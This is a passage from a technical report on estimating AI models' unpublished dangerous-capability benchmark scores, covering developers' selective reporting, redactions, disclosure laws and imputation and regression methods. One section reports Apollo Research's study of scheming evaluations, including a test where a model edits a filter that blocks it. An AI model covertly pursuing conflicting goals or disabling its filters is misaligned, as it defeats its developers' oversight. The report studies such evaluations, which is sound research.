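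The design also makes it hard to detect when one developer withholds a bad score on a benchmark that another developer reports. The benchmark counts as reported for all eight developers if any one of them published a score, even though the withheld score is missing from the data. Epoch AI also ran three of the nine reported benchmarks itself (FrontierMath, a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier and the coding test SWE-bench Verified), so developers had little chance to select those scores.

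Most of the test's benchmarks are also the wrong kind for estimating a dangerous capability. Going by the dates in the paper, Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, is the only one of the nine that measures one. The others cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and video. Developers want high scores on those, and Ho and colleagues looked for scores that were too high. Withholding a high hacking score would, if anything, have narrowed the gap.

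### What developers report about dangerous capabilities

For its late 2025 safety index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recorded which dangerous-capability tests eight companies had described for their flagship models. The table shows the findings in three areas.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research and development |
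|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biology only | Reported | Reported |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Reported, mainly biology | Reported | Reported |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reported | Reported | Reported, five of seven tests |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Mentioned with few details | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Reported | Reported | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
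| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of these gaps depend on which company made the model. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba described no tests in any of the three areas, so nothing suggests that they published good results and hid bad ones. They may have run no tests, or kept everything private. A regression fitted to the published scores therefore describes mainly American models, and analysts can't directly check whether it holds for the others.

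xAI's record is more uneven, since it reported on biology and cyber but not on AI research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, still found no data from xAI in that area. A gap that lasts this long is more likely to reflect a standing decision than a reaction to one alarming score. Still, a company can also make a standing decision because it expects bad results.

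The 2026 index's grades for risk assessment are C+ for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, D− for xAI, and F for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. These grades partly reflect how seriously a company tests, but they also cover things like rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, so they are a poor measure of selective publication.

Even a published result can leave out what a reader needs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for describing chemical and biological evaluations. Seven of the 23 criteria assessed were not met, even partly, by any of the reports. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities,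 or the concrete results that would have changed its conclusions. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the typical report probably left out more.

Two of their examples show how an omission can change a reader's impression of danger. OpenAI tested o3 on an early multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio used the harder version, which asks for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An analyst with only the first pair of scores would have concluded that OpenAI's models had stopped improving at virology. OpenAI had an innocent reason for the omission, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out.

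In the Gemini report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Without the expert scores, the model's results had looked less worrying.

The comparison with STREAM, like the institute's index, can't show whether a company ran another test and left it out. Reed and colleagues judged how well developers described the benchmarks they chose to include, and excluded red teaming and human uplift studies.

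### Results that developers ran and withheld

Evidence of withholding has to come from someone who saw the unpublished results. The best-known early case involved Chatbot Arena, a commercial leaderboard that ranks models by which of two anonymous answers users prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites the study in arguing that outside evaluators need stable access to models so that developers can't cherry-pick their best runs.

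If 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores scatter normally around the true value, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 10 rating points, that is about 20 points. A developer that ran a dangerous-capability test several times and published only the lowest score would understate the model's capability in the same way. Neither case leaves a gap in the score table, so counting missing results would not reveal the error.

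A more recent case involves dangerous capabilities directly. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on condition that the company could redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

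On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, which had read a private version of the report along with other internal data, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a model is this close to a threshold, an outsider with only the public version lacks the evidence that matters most.

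Redactions do not always matter this much. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redacted information was unimportant to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew partly on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and some results of its internal monitoring. The exercises covered different questions, so comparing them can't show whether companies are becoming more secretive.

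Anthropic's stated reason was competition, and nothing in METR's account suggests embarrassment. For the statistics, the motive matters less than whether the decision depended on the result. If a company removes whatever would help its rivals most, its most advanced results are the most likely to be missing. The results are then not missing at random, and estimates for the strongest models will tend to be too low. METR's published conclusions help a little because they limit what the missing evidence could have shown.

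### Innocent reasons for gaps

Most cells are probably empty for ordinary reasons rather than concealment, such as cost or, as may be the case for GPT-5.4 Pro, reliance on a related model's results. Outside evaluators are also short of time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies also need staff to arrange and supervise outside testing, and giving evaluators more access increases the risk that technical secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person. If they are right, companies will have less reason to cite these constraints for future gaps, even though the constraints help explain past ones.

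Developers also drop tests that have become too easy. Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near the top. Retiring such a test is not suspicious, but the missing scores would have been high, so an analyst who fills the gaps with the average of older models will put in numbers that are too low.

Security is another legitimate reason. Google DeepMind left out two of the seven tests in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, because they required internet access. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold example questions and testing methods for fear of helping attackers. Governments also withhold information about evaluations. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release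 it publicly.

These explanations predict somewhat different gaps. A developer that retires a saturated test will usually put a harder one in its place. When security is the concern, the developer can often still publish an overall score or let an outside evaluator confirm it. The most suspicious gap is a single missing score on a test that the developer reported for the models before and after. A missing score is also harder to excuse when the test is cheap to run.

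When an outsider later runs a missing test, the analyst can make a better check by predicting the score from the results that were public at the time and comparing the prediction with the new result. One unexpected score is weak evidence, but if late results on dangerous-capability tests are repeatedly higher than predicted, and late results that had been missing for known, harmless reasons are not, selective reporting becomes the best explanation. Records like the one kept by Gray Swan, which writes its own benchmarks and runs each new release on them, would make such comparisons easier if they covered more dangerous capabilities. Without such records, analysts have to assume how strong the selection might be, for example with a selection model, and see how much the estimate changes.

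### What the law requires developers to report

Three sets of rules now limit what the largest developers can leave out, although none requires them to publish every result.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, and to document the results. Companies must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but need not publish it. Under a voluntary Code of Practice, companies also send the AI Office a report on each such model. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. European regulators may therefore be able to fill in cells that are empty for everyone else. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues criticise as too vague a word.

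California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own safety framework, including the results, and describe the role of outside evaluators. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, say what kind of information it removed and why.

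New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. Neither state specifies which evaluations developers must run. If a developer's framework doesn't require a test of exploit writing, the developer can release a model without running one and has no redaction to explain.

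## Estimate by filling the gaps first and regressing second

In impute-then-regress, the analyst fills in the missing input scores, then fits an ordinary regression to the completed table. The method is appealing largely because any standard software can run the regression. The danger is that the regression gives a filled-in score the same weight as a measured one.

### The procedure

There are five steps, and each involves a choice that can change the estimate.

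1. Transform the scores. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100, so a model usually finds it harder to go from 90 to 95 than from 50 to 55. The logit transform, log(s / (100 − s)), stretches both ends. It turns a score of 50 into 0, 12 into −1.99 and 88 into 1.99. A score of exactly 0 would become minus infinity, so the analyst has to nudge it upwards first. The size of the nudge matters on a hard exploit test where many models score 0, because 0.1 becomes −6.9 and 1 becomes −4.6.
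2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means "one standard deviation above the average model", whatever the test. The analyst should compute the mean and standard deviation without any scores set aside for checking the method.
3. Fill the missing inputs. This is the main decision, and the options differ a lot in what they assume. It is safer to keep the target scores out of the filling. The new model has no target score, so the analyst would otherwise fill its inputs by a different rule from the one used for the other models.
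4. Regress the target on the completed inputs, using only models whose target score is known. The analyst has to decide how many inputs the data can support. With four such models and three inputs, a regression with an intercept will fit all four points exactly and reveal nothing about its own error.
5. Return to the original scale by undoing the standardisation and then the logit. Errors change size on the way back. Half a logit unit takes a prediction of 50 up to 62, but takes a prediction of 5 only to 8.

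The invented models A to E show how much the filling can matter. Only four of them have exploit scores, too few for a regression on three separate inputs, so the regression here uses the inputs' average. The inputs are on similar scales, so the example omits transforming and standardising them. The table compares filling each gap with the column's mean and filling it with a prediction from the model's coding score. Model D has no exploit score, so it contributes only to the fills.

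| Model | Coding | Science | Security knowledge | Average input, gaps filled with column means | Average input, gaps predicted from coding | Exploit writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 61 | 55 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 12 |
| B | 57 | – | 63 | 64.4 | 62.5 | 21 |
| C | 66 | 74 | – | 68.2 | 70.5 | 34 |
| E | 79 | – | – | 72.3 | 81.8 | 52 |
| New | 75 | 80 | – | 73.2 | 78.2 | ? |

Filling gaps with column means makes the new model look stronger than model E, even though E beat it at coding, because E has two gaps and the fills pull its average towards the middle. Regressing the logit of the exploit score on these averages gives an estimate of 49 for the new model. Filling the gaps with predictions from coding scores puts the two models back in the right order and gives an estimate of 46. The difference is only three points, but it could be larger in real tables, which have many more gaps.

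### Four ways to fill the gaps

Filling gaps with column means requires the strongest assumption, that scores are missing completely at random. The average of the published scores is a fair estimate of the unpublished ones only if that assumption holds. Even then, the method ignores everything else known about the model, so it fills in the same score for the weakest model and the strongest.

Chained equations do better by using the other columns. The best-known version is MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations). It starts with rough fills, such as column means. It then regresses one column's observed scores on all the other columns and replaces that column's rough fills with the predictions. It does this for each column in turn and repeats the cycle until the fills stop changing much. Analysts usually add random noise to the fills and repeat the whole process to get several completed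 tables, because the differences between them show how uncertain the fills are. MICE in its usual form assumes that scores are missing at random given the other columns. It also needs enough models to fit all those regressions, and benchmark tables often don't have them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two benchmarks often share only five to 12 models, so they avoided regressing on several benchmarks at once.

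A single-factor curve replaces all those regressions with one number per model. The curve that Ho and colleagues used in their test for strategic reporting can also fill gaps:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's tasks vary less in difficulty, because models then go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them within a small range of capability. GPT-5 has an estimated capability of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4, it would score sigmoid(4 × (2.65 − 2.5)), or about 65%.

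Ho and colleagues fitted the curve by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty. They therefore fixed the scale by setting one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, to difficulty 0 and slope 1.

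This method can handle gaps that depend on general capability, such as when developers run a hard test only on strong models, as long as each model has enough other scores to place it on the capability scale. It goes wrong when the gaps depend on whether a model does unusually well or badly for its capability, such as when a developer withholds an exploit score because it is surprisingly high.

Ho and colleagues think the curve probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them and most of the data lie on the flat bottom of the sigmoid. If so, the curve will tend to predict scores that are too low for the next, stronger model, which matters for dangerous-capability tests.

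Low-rank matrix completion allows more than one factor. It assumes that a few hidden numbers for each model and each benchmark explain most of the table. A standard version called Soft-Impute fills the gaps with rough guesses, finds the closest table that a few factors could produce, restores the observed scores, and repeats the last two steps. The mathematical guarantees for such methods usually require the gaps to be scattered uniformly over the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that public scores don't meet this requirement, because popular models and benchmarks are over-represented.

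### BenchPress

BenchPress is the completion method that Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose after trying seven transforms with each of 12 prediction methods. It applies the logit to percentage scores, leaves other scales (such as chess-style Elo ratings) alone, and standardises every column. For model m and benchmark b, it then predicts

x̂(m, b) = overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂).

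The model offset is how far the model's average score lies above or below the overall mean, and the benchmark offset is the same measure for the benchmark's average score. The last term is the rank-2 correction, which uses two numbers for each model, u₁ and u₂, and two for each benchmark, v₁ and v₂. The correction is large when a model is strong in the direction that raises scores on a benchmark.

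BenchPress finds these numbers by alternating least squares. It holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while solving for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty (λ = 0.1) pulls all the numbers towards zero, so a benchmark with few scores gets little correction. The final prediction averages ten runs from different random starting points.

The formula simplifies because standardising has already centred every column at zero, which makes the overall mean and the benchmark offsets zero. The standardised prediction is then the model's average standing plus the correction, and the analyst restores the benchmark's difficulty by undoing the standardisation. Suppose a new model's published scores average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and its correction for the exploit test is −0.2. The prediction is 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. If the exploit column has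 a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.9 on the logit scale, the prediction converts to −0.1 on that scale, or a score of about 47.5%.

The case for two factors comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who hid known scores, completed the table by Soft-Impute with different numbers of factors, and found the smallest error at two. They repeated the test with the newest 17 models removed from the table and predicted one at a time, so that the predictions could not draw on scores from close siblings. Two factors were still best on the logit scale, but one, two and three did about equally well on the raw scale.

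They also looked at parts of the table with no gaps, where they could measure directly how much of the variation each factor explains.

| Benchmarks | Models | Explained by one factor | Explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Four benchmarks can't have more than four factors, and six models can't have more than five once the columns are centred, so two factors were bound to explain a good deal. The complete blocks also consist of popular benchmarks, which seldom measure dangerous capabilities. The hidden-score test is better evidence, but it doesn't match BenchPress exactly. BenchPress adds two factors on top of the model offsets, which makes it a little more flexible than the test's two-factor completions.

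The first factor is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign and fairly similar size on it. The second factor separates long-document tests and some coding tests from web search and competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention other researchers' suggestion that this factor may partly reflect how much a model was trained on each kind of task.

### How accurate it is

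BenchPress predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing the column average. Repeat runs of the same test can differ by one to three points, so there is little room to improve the typical prediction.

Simpler regressions were about as accurate as BenchPress on the cells they could predict. One picks up to seven benchmarks that track the target closely, fits a separate line from each and averages the predictions, giving more weight to the better-fitting lines. Its median error was 4.64 points, against 4.63 for BenchPress, but it predicted only 84% of the hidden cells. A version that compares models instead of benchmarks had a median error of 4.66 points and covered 74%. Both leave a cell blank when too few models or benchmarks overlap.

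This comparison probably makes the regressions look better than they are, because the cells they skip are likely to be hard to predict. For a dangerous-capability test with scores from only a handful of models, the regression may well return nothing while BenchPress returns a number. That number is more useful than no estimate only if the analyst also reports its uncertainty.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated that uncertainty from the errors on other hidden scores. Their intervals, built to contain the true score 90% of the time, were about 27 points wide. An interval of that width around an estimate of 46 would run from about 32 to 60 and could easily include a safety threshold. Intervals are wider when few models have scores on the target test. In an experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, 80% intervals were about 32 points wide when BenchPress was given five scores on the target test,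 and 23 points wide when it was given 20. Predictions were also worse for weaker models and for models with no close match in the table. A frontier model with an unusual mix of skills would lack a close match.

The method has also worked on other data. Its median error was 4.43 points on an enlarged table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks. On scores from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, its median error was 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for guessing the benchmark's median.

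Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when the prompt included the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.7 points when it didn't. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5 had memorized some published results, so they might not help with a score that nobody has published.

All of these errors come from scores hidden at random, which makes the gaps in the test much more innocent than many real ones.

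### Predicting the target directly

The target score is also an empty cell, so a completion method can fill it along with the rest, without a separate regression. This seems to work better on a sparse table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with an older approach, observational scaling laws, which reduces a set of standard benchmarks to a few capability measures and then regresses each target on them. The older approach needs complete inputs, so they first filled the gaps in two different ways.

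| Method | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| Fill the eight best-covered columns, then regress | 5.94 |
| Fill the whole table, then regress | 12.17 |
| BenchPress, predicting the target directly | 4.63 |

Filling the whole table and then regressing did worse than guessing the column average. More than three-quarters of the table was empty, so the regression learned mostly from filled-in values, and for many targets it had fewer models to learn from than parameters to estimate. An analyst who wants a separate regression should use a few inputs that have few missing values.

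The older approach may still be better in some cases. It was designed for tables with less than 5% of their scores missing, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it better for predicting a much stronger model's performance from weaker models alone, which is often the task with a new frontier model. A separate regression is also the natural choice when the target isn't a benchmark score, such as a measure in hours.

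### What newer methods add

Two methods from 2026 try to improve on this, one by learning from artificial tables and the other by using more than the scores.

*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) presents MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with gaps. It fills a real table in a single pass, without further training. Some of the artificial gaps depended on the missing values themselves, so the training included data that are not missing at random.

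Saha and colleagues tested it on 42 small tables of data, such as car prices and pollution readings, after hiding values in 11 ways. The next table gives the errors for three of these ways. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the hidden values, so always guessing their true average would give an error of 1.

| Method | Gaps completely random | Gaps depend on other columns | Gaps depend on the missing value |
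|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 1.00 | 1.30 | 2.54 |
| Soft-Impute | 1.01 | 1.42 | 3.37 |
| MatrixFormer | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.95 |

Every method gets much worse when the gaps depend on the missing value. The unit exaggerates this somewhat, because values hidden for being high tend to be close together and so have a small standard deviation. MatrixFormer does best in all three columns, but its lead in the last one depends on real gaps resembling the ones it was trained on, which we can't confirm from the published scores.

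MatrixFormer's record on benchmark scores is mixed. Saha and colleagues tested it on an early version of the BenchPress table, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and revealed up to 15 scores for each model they were predicting. Its error was 0.91 standard deviations, against 1.18 for a simpler method based on correlations between benchmarks, but the simpler method did about as badly on that table as guessing the average. On a complete table of 57 subject tests, the simpler method was slightly better, at 0.27 against 0.29. Saha and colleagues did not test BenchPress's own prediction method, so it is unclear whether an analyst should prefer that or MatrixFormer. MatrixFormer produces a probability distribution for each missing score, which would suit a regulator worried that the score might be high, but Saha and colleagues have not yet checked whether those probabilities are accurate.

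The other improvement comes from looking at what models wrote. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses stored answers to individual test questions. Software converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two models count as similar if they give similar answers to similar questions, even when they never took the same test. The method predicts a missing score by averaging the scores of the five most similar models that took the test.

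Combining this with a low-rank method much like BenchPress worked better than the low-rank method alone. On 45 models and 16 tasks, the average error fell from 9.6 points to 6.9. On a second collection of 93 models and 18 tasks, it fell only from 10.5 to 10.0, though the gain was larger when just ten models were available. Helm and colleagues predicted each model using only models from other developers, which made the test harder than most real cases.

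Dangerous-capability testing often involves a small group of comparable models, so this could be valuable. However, the experiments used tasks such as mathematics, law and translation, and Helm and colleagues hid scores uniformly at random. They point out that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and the expected result. Stored answers to virology or exploit tests are also unlikely to be public, so a government institute or outside evaluator that keeps its own records is better placed to use the method than someone working from system cards.

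### Do general scores predict dangerous capability?

Everything so far has been about benchmarks in general. Whether the same approach works for dangerous capabilities depends on how closely they follow general ability, and the evidence varies a lot by capability.

The most encouraging result is for predicting METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model can complete at a set success rate (usually 50%). The time horizon is a reasonable guide to how much a model could do without supervision, though it isn't a test of harm. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability number to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both, and checked it on the rest. The R-squared was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

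The errors can still be large in practice, because the line predicts the logarithm of the horizon. Its slope is 3.69, so an error of 0.2 in a model's estimated capability changes the predicted horizon by a factor of about two. For comparison, GPT-5 and the older o3 differed by 0.14 in capability.

Another, more general reason for caution about high correlations is that almost everything about AI models has improved with time, so nearly any two measures will correlate when the sample runs from old models to new ones. An analyst with a missing score usually wants to know how one current model compares with others of its generation, which is harder to estimate. In an example from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a benchmark of professional work and a benchmark of web search had a correlation of 0.99, but this means little because only five models had scores on both. All five were frontier models, and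 whichever was strongest overall tended to score highest on each benchmark.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) partly deals with this by fitting its methods on the older of 38 models and predicting the scores of the newer ones. The study used six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. A general-ability score computed from five of the benchmarks predicted the sixth with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for Chatbot Arena ratings and 14.6 for release date alone.

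Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Arena ratings to forecast scores on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and two other tests of models working as agents. They chose Arena ratings mainly because nearly every frontier model had one. The backtest did not cover Cybench, so the errors above are weak evidence of how well general ability predicts hacking.

Their work also shows that a model has no single score to predict, because the score depends on the software around the model. With their own simple software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. The 29-point difference is six times BenchPress's median error. Before estimating a missing exploit score, the analyst has to decide how much effort to assume the tester makes.

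The most discouraging result comes from Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025). Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. In May 2024, Apollo built tests of two abilities that it thought scheming would require: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know. In one test, a model had to notice that a filter was blocking a word it needed and edit the filter. In December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. It later ran both sets on 22 models, a hundred times per test, to see whether the early tests would have given a useful warning.

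Scores on the precursor tests explained little of the variation in scheming scores. Apollo also looked for a precursor score below which no model schemed much. It tried a range of paired thresholds, but the pairs that worked were often trivial. The easy versions of the tests were somewhat useful, but the hard ones were useless or misleading, partly because they depended on a single insight that even strong models missed. Apollo concluded that evaluators should test the capability of interest directly where they can.

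General ability predicted scheming no better. Its correlation with the precursor tests was 0.82, but its correlation with scheming was only 0.41, which was not statistically significant. If the calculation included all 22 models, the 95% interval for the scheming correlation runs from about zero to 0.7, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Apollo calls the work a research note and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. Scheming is also a difficult test case because the tests partly measure whether a model is inclined to scheme, as well as whether it can. Tests of writing exploits or answering virology questions come closer to measuring ability alone, at least when safeguards are off, so their results should be easier to predict.

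The BenchPress table includes CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. CyberGym is near one extreme of the second factor, next to competition mathematics and web search, while several coding tests are at the other. Coding scores may therefore be a worse guide to hacking ability than most people expect. But the tests at CyberGym's end are mostly newer, so their age may explain some of the contrast. In biology, SecureBio's results show GPT-6.2 Astra scoring higher than the previous model on virology but lower on molecular biology, and a single capability number can't reproduce that pattern.

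Developers can also deliberately train a dangerous skill to be stronger or weaker than a model's general ability suggests. Ho and colleagues found signs of specialisation in ordinary benchmarks. Claude models did better than their curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit writing, so estimates from its coding scores are too high. If a developer instead added specialised hacking data, the estimate would be too low for the model that most needed testing.

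## Estimate with a regression that adapts to the evaluations available

If a developer leaves out a score because it is high, the omission is evidence about the model. Filling in the missing score before running the regression hides that evidence. Bertsimas and colleagues designed adaptive linear regression to use it. Their method predicts the target score from the observed input scores and from which input scores are missing, so a missing score can raise or lower the estimate.

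Adapting the regression to the available evaluations changes what the analyst is estimating. Suppose a new model has a coding score of 75 and no published security score. An analyst could predict the average target score of all models with a coding score of 75, or only of those that also lack a security score. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) shows that these two averages can differ, and that the second gives more accurate predictions when they do. With enough data, an analyst can estimate the second average even if the inputs aren't missing at random. But the estimate is only useful if a missing score indicates the same thing about the new model as it did about the earlier ones.

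### The forms, from rigid to flexible

All versions of the method share one formula:

Ŷ = b(M) + Σ_j w_j(M) × (1 − M_j) × X_j.

Here b is the intercept and w_j is the weight on input j. The factor (1 − M_j) is 0 when input j is missing, so a missing input adds nothing to the sum. The versions differ in how much the intercept and weights can change with the missingness pattern M.

The static form uses the same intercept and weights whichever evaluations are missing, so b(M) = b₀ and w_j(M) = w_j. A missing input adds nothing to the prediction, just as if it were filled with 0. On a raw percentage scale, 0 is the lowest possible score, so the analyst should first subtract each column's observed mean. Zero then represents an average score, and the static form becomes ordinary mean filling.

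The adaptive intercept keeps the weights fixed but adds a constant for each missing input:

b(M) = b₀ + Σ_j b_j M_j.

If models without a security score tend to have exploit scores 10 points higher than predicted from their other inputs, the regression can add about 10 points whenever the security score is missing.

The affine form also lets the weights change. Each missing input k adds a correction W_jk to the weight on input j:

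w_j(M) = w_0j + Σ_k W_jk M_k.

The weights change because the remaining inputs have to stand in for the missing one. Suppose the exploit score is 0.4 × coding + 0.5 × security, and the security score rises by 0.6 points on average for each extra point of coding. If the security score is missing at random, the best weight on coding rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (Le Morvan, Prost and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best predictor from incomplete inputs usually isn't linear, even when the target is a linear function of the complete inputs. When the inputs follow a joint normal distribution, that predictor needs products of the observed scores and the missingness indicators. The affine form includes the simplest of these products. A polynomial version adds corrections for combinations of missing inputs, such as science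 and security.

The piecewise form sorts the missingness patterns into Q groups and fits a separate regression in each:

w_j(M) = w_jq when M belongs to group q.

Bertsimas and colleagues build the groups one split at a time. They start with all the models together, try splitting them by whether each input is present, and keep the split that reduces the error most. They stop when, for example, another split would make a group too small.

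The most flexible form fits a separate set of weights for every possible pattern M, so w_j(M) = w_j,M. It shares nothing between patterns, even those that differ by a single blank cell.

| Form | What changes with the gaps | Coefficients for 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 21 |
| Adaptive intercept | The intercept | 41 |
| Affine | The weights, with one correction per missing input | 420, before an intercept |
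| Piecewise, with three groups | Everything, but only between groups | 63 |
| One model per pattern | Everything | About 21 million, before intercepts |

For d inputs, the adaptive intercept needs d weights, d corrections and one baseline intercept, or 2d + 1 coefficients. The affine form needs d + d². With 20 inputs, that is 420 coefficients, 20 of which have no effect because each would correct an input's weight only when that input is missing.

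### Too few models for most of the forms

The filtered table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has 84 models, and the affine form with 20 inputs has five times as many coefficients. Even the adaptive intercept's 41 coefficients are too many in practice, because only models with a known target score can be used to fit them, and the average benchmark in the table has scores from about 20 models. An analyst with 20 usable models should probably keep two or three inputs, which reduces the adaptive intercept to five or seven coefficients.

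If we fit a separate regression for each missingness pattern, we run out of data even sooner. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), a study based on health records, patients fell into 16 missingness patterns, with between one and 243 patients in each. The problem is worse for score tables, because with 20 inputs nearly every AI model is likely to have its own pattern. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) notes that separate fits give unstable results in small samples, and that the best regressions for different patterns may have a lot in common.

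Catoire and colleagues tested separate fits on 678 accident patients, predicting severe injury from four inputs. They measured the error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). Separate fits scored 0.165 overall, against 0.228 for standard imputation, but they did worse than imputation on the rarer patterns. For example, on 15 patients who lacked the same two inputs, separate fits scored 0.343 and imputation scored 0.236. Giving every patient a probability of 21.7%, the share who were severely injured, would have scored 0.170 overall, which is only slightly worse than separate fits and better than imputation.

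### Bias against the number of coefficients

Bertsimas and colleagues express the trade-off between forms as an upper limit on the expected squared error:

E[(Y − Ŷ)²] ≤ σ² + 8B + c × max(σ², L) × p × (1 + log n)/n.

The first term, σ², is noise that no method could predict. B is an upper bound on the bias, which is the average squared gap between the true relation and the closest one the chosen form can produce. The last term is the error from estimating p coefficients from n models, where L is the largest value the true relation can take and c is an unspecified constant. The theorem assumes that the true relation is linear within each pattern, so B is 0 when a separate regression is fitted to each pattern. It also assumes that predictions are clipped to the range from −L to L.

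A more flexible form can reduce the bias but has more coefficients to estimate. Going from 41 coefficients to 420 makes the last term about ten times larger. An analyst would need roughly 1,300 models, rather than 84, to bring it back to its original level.

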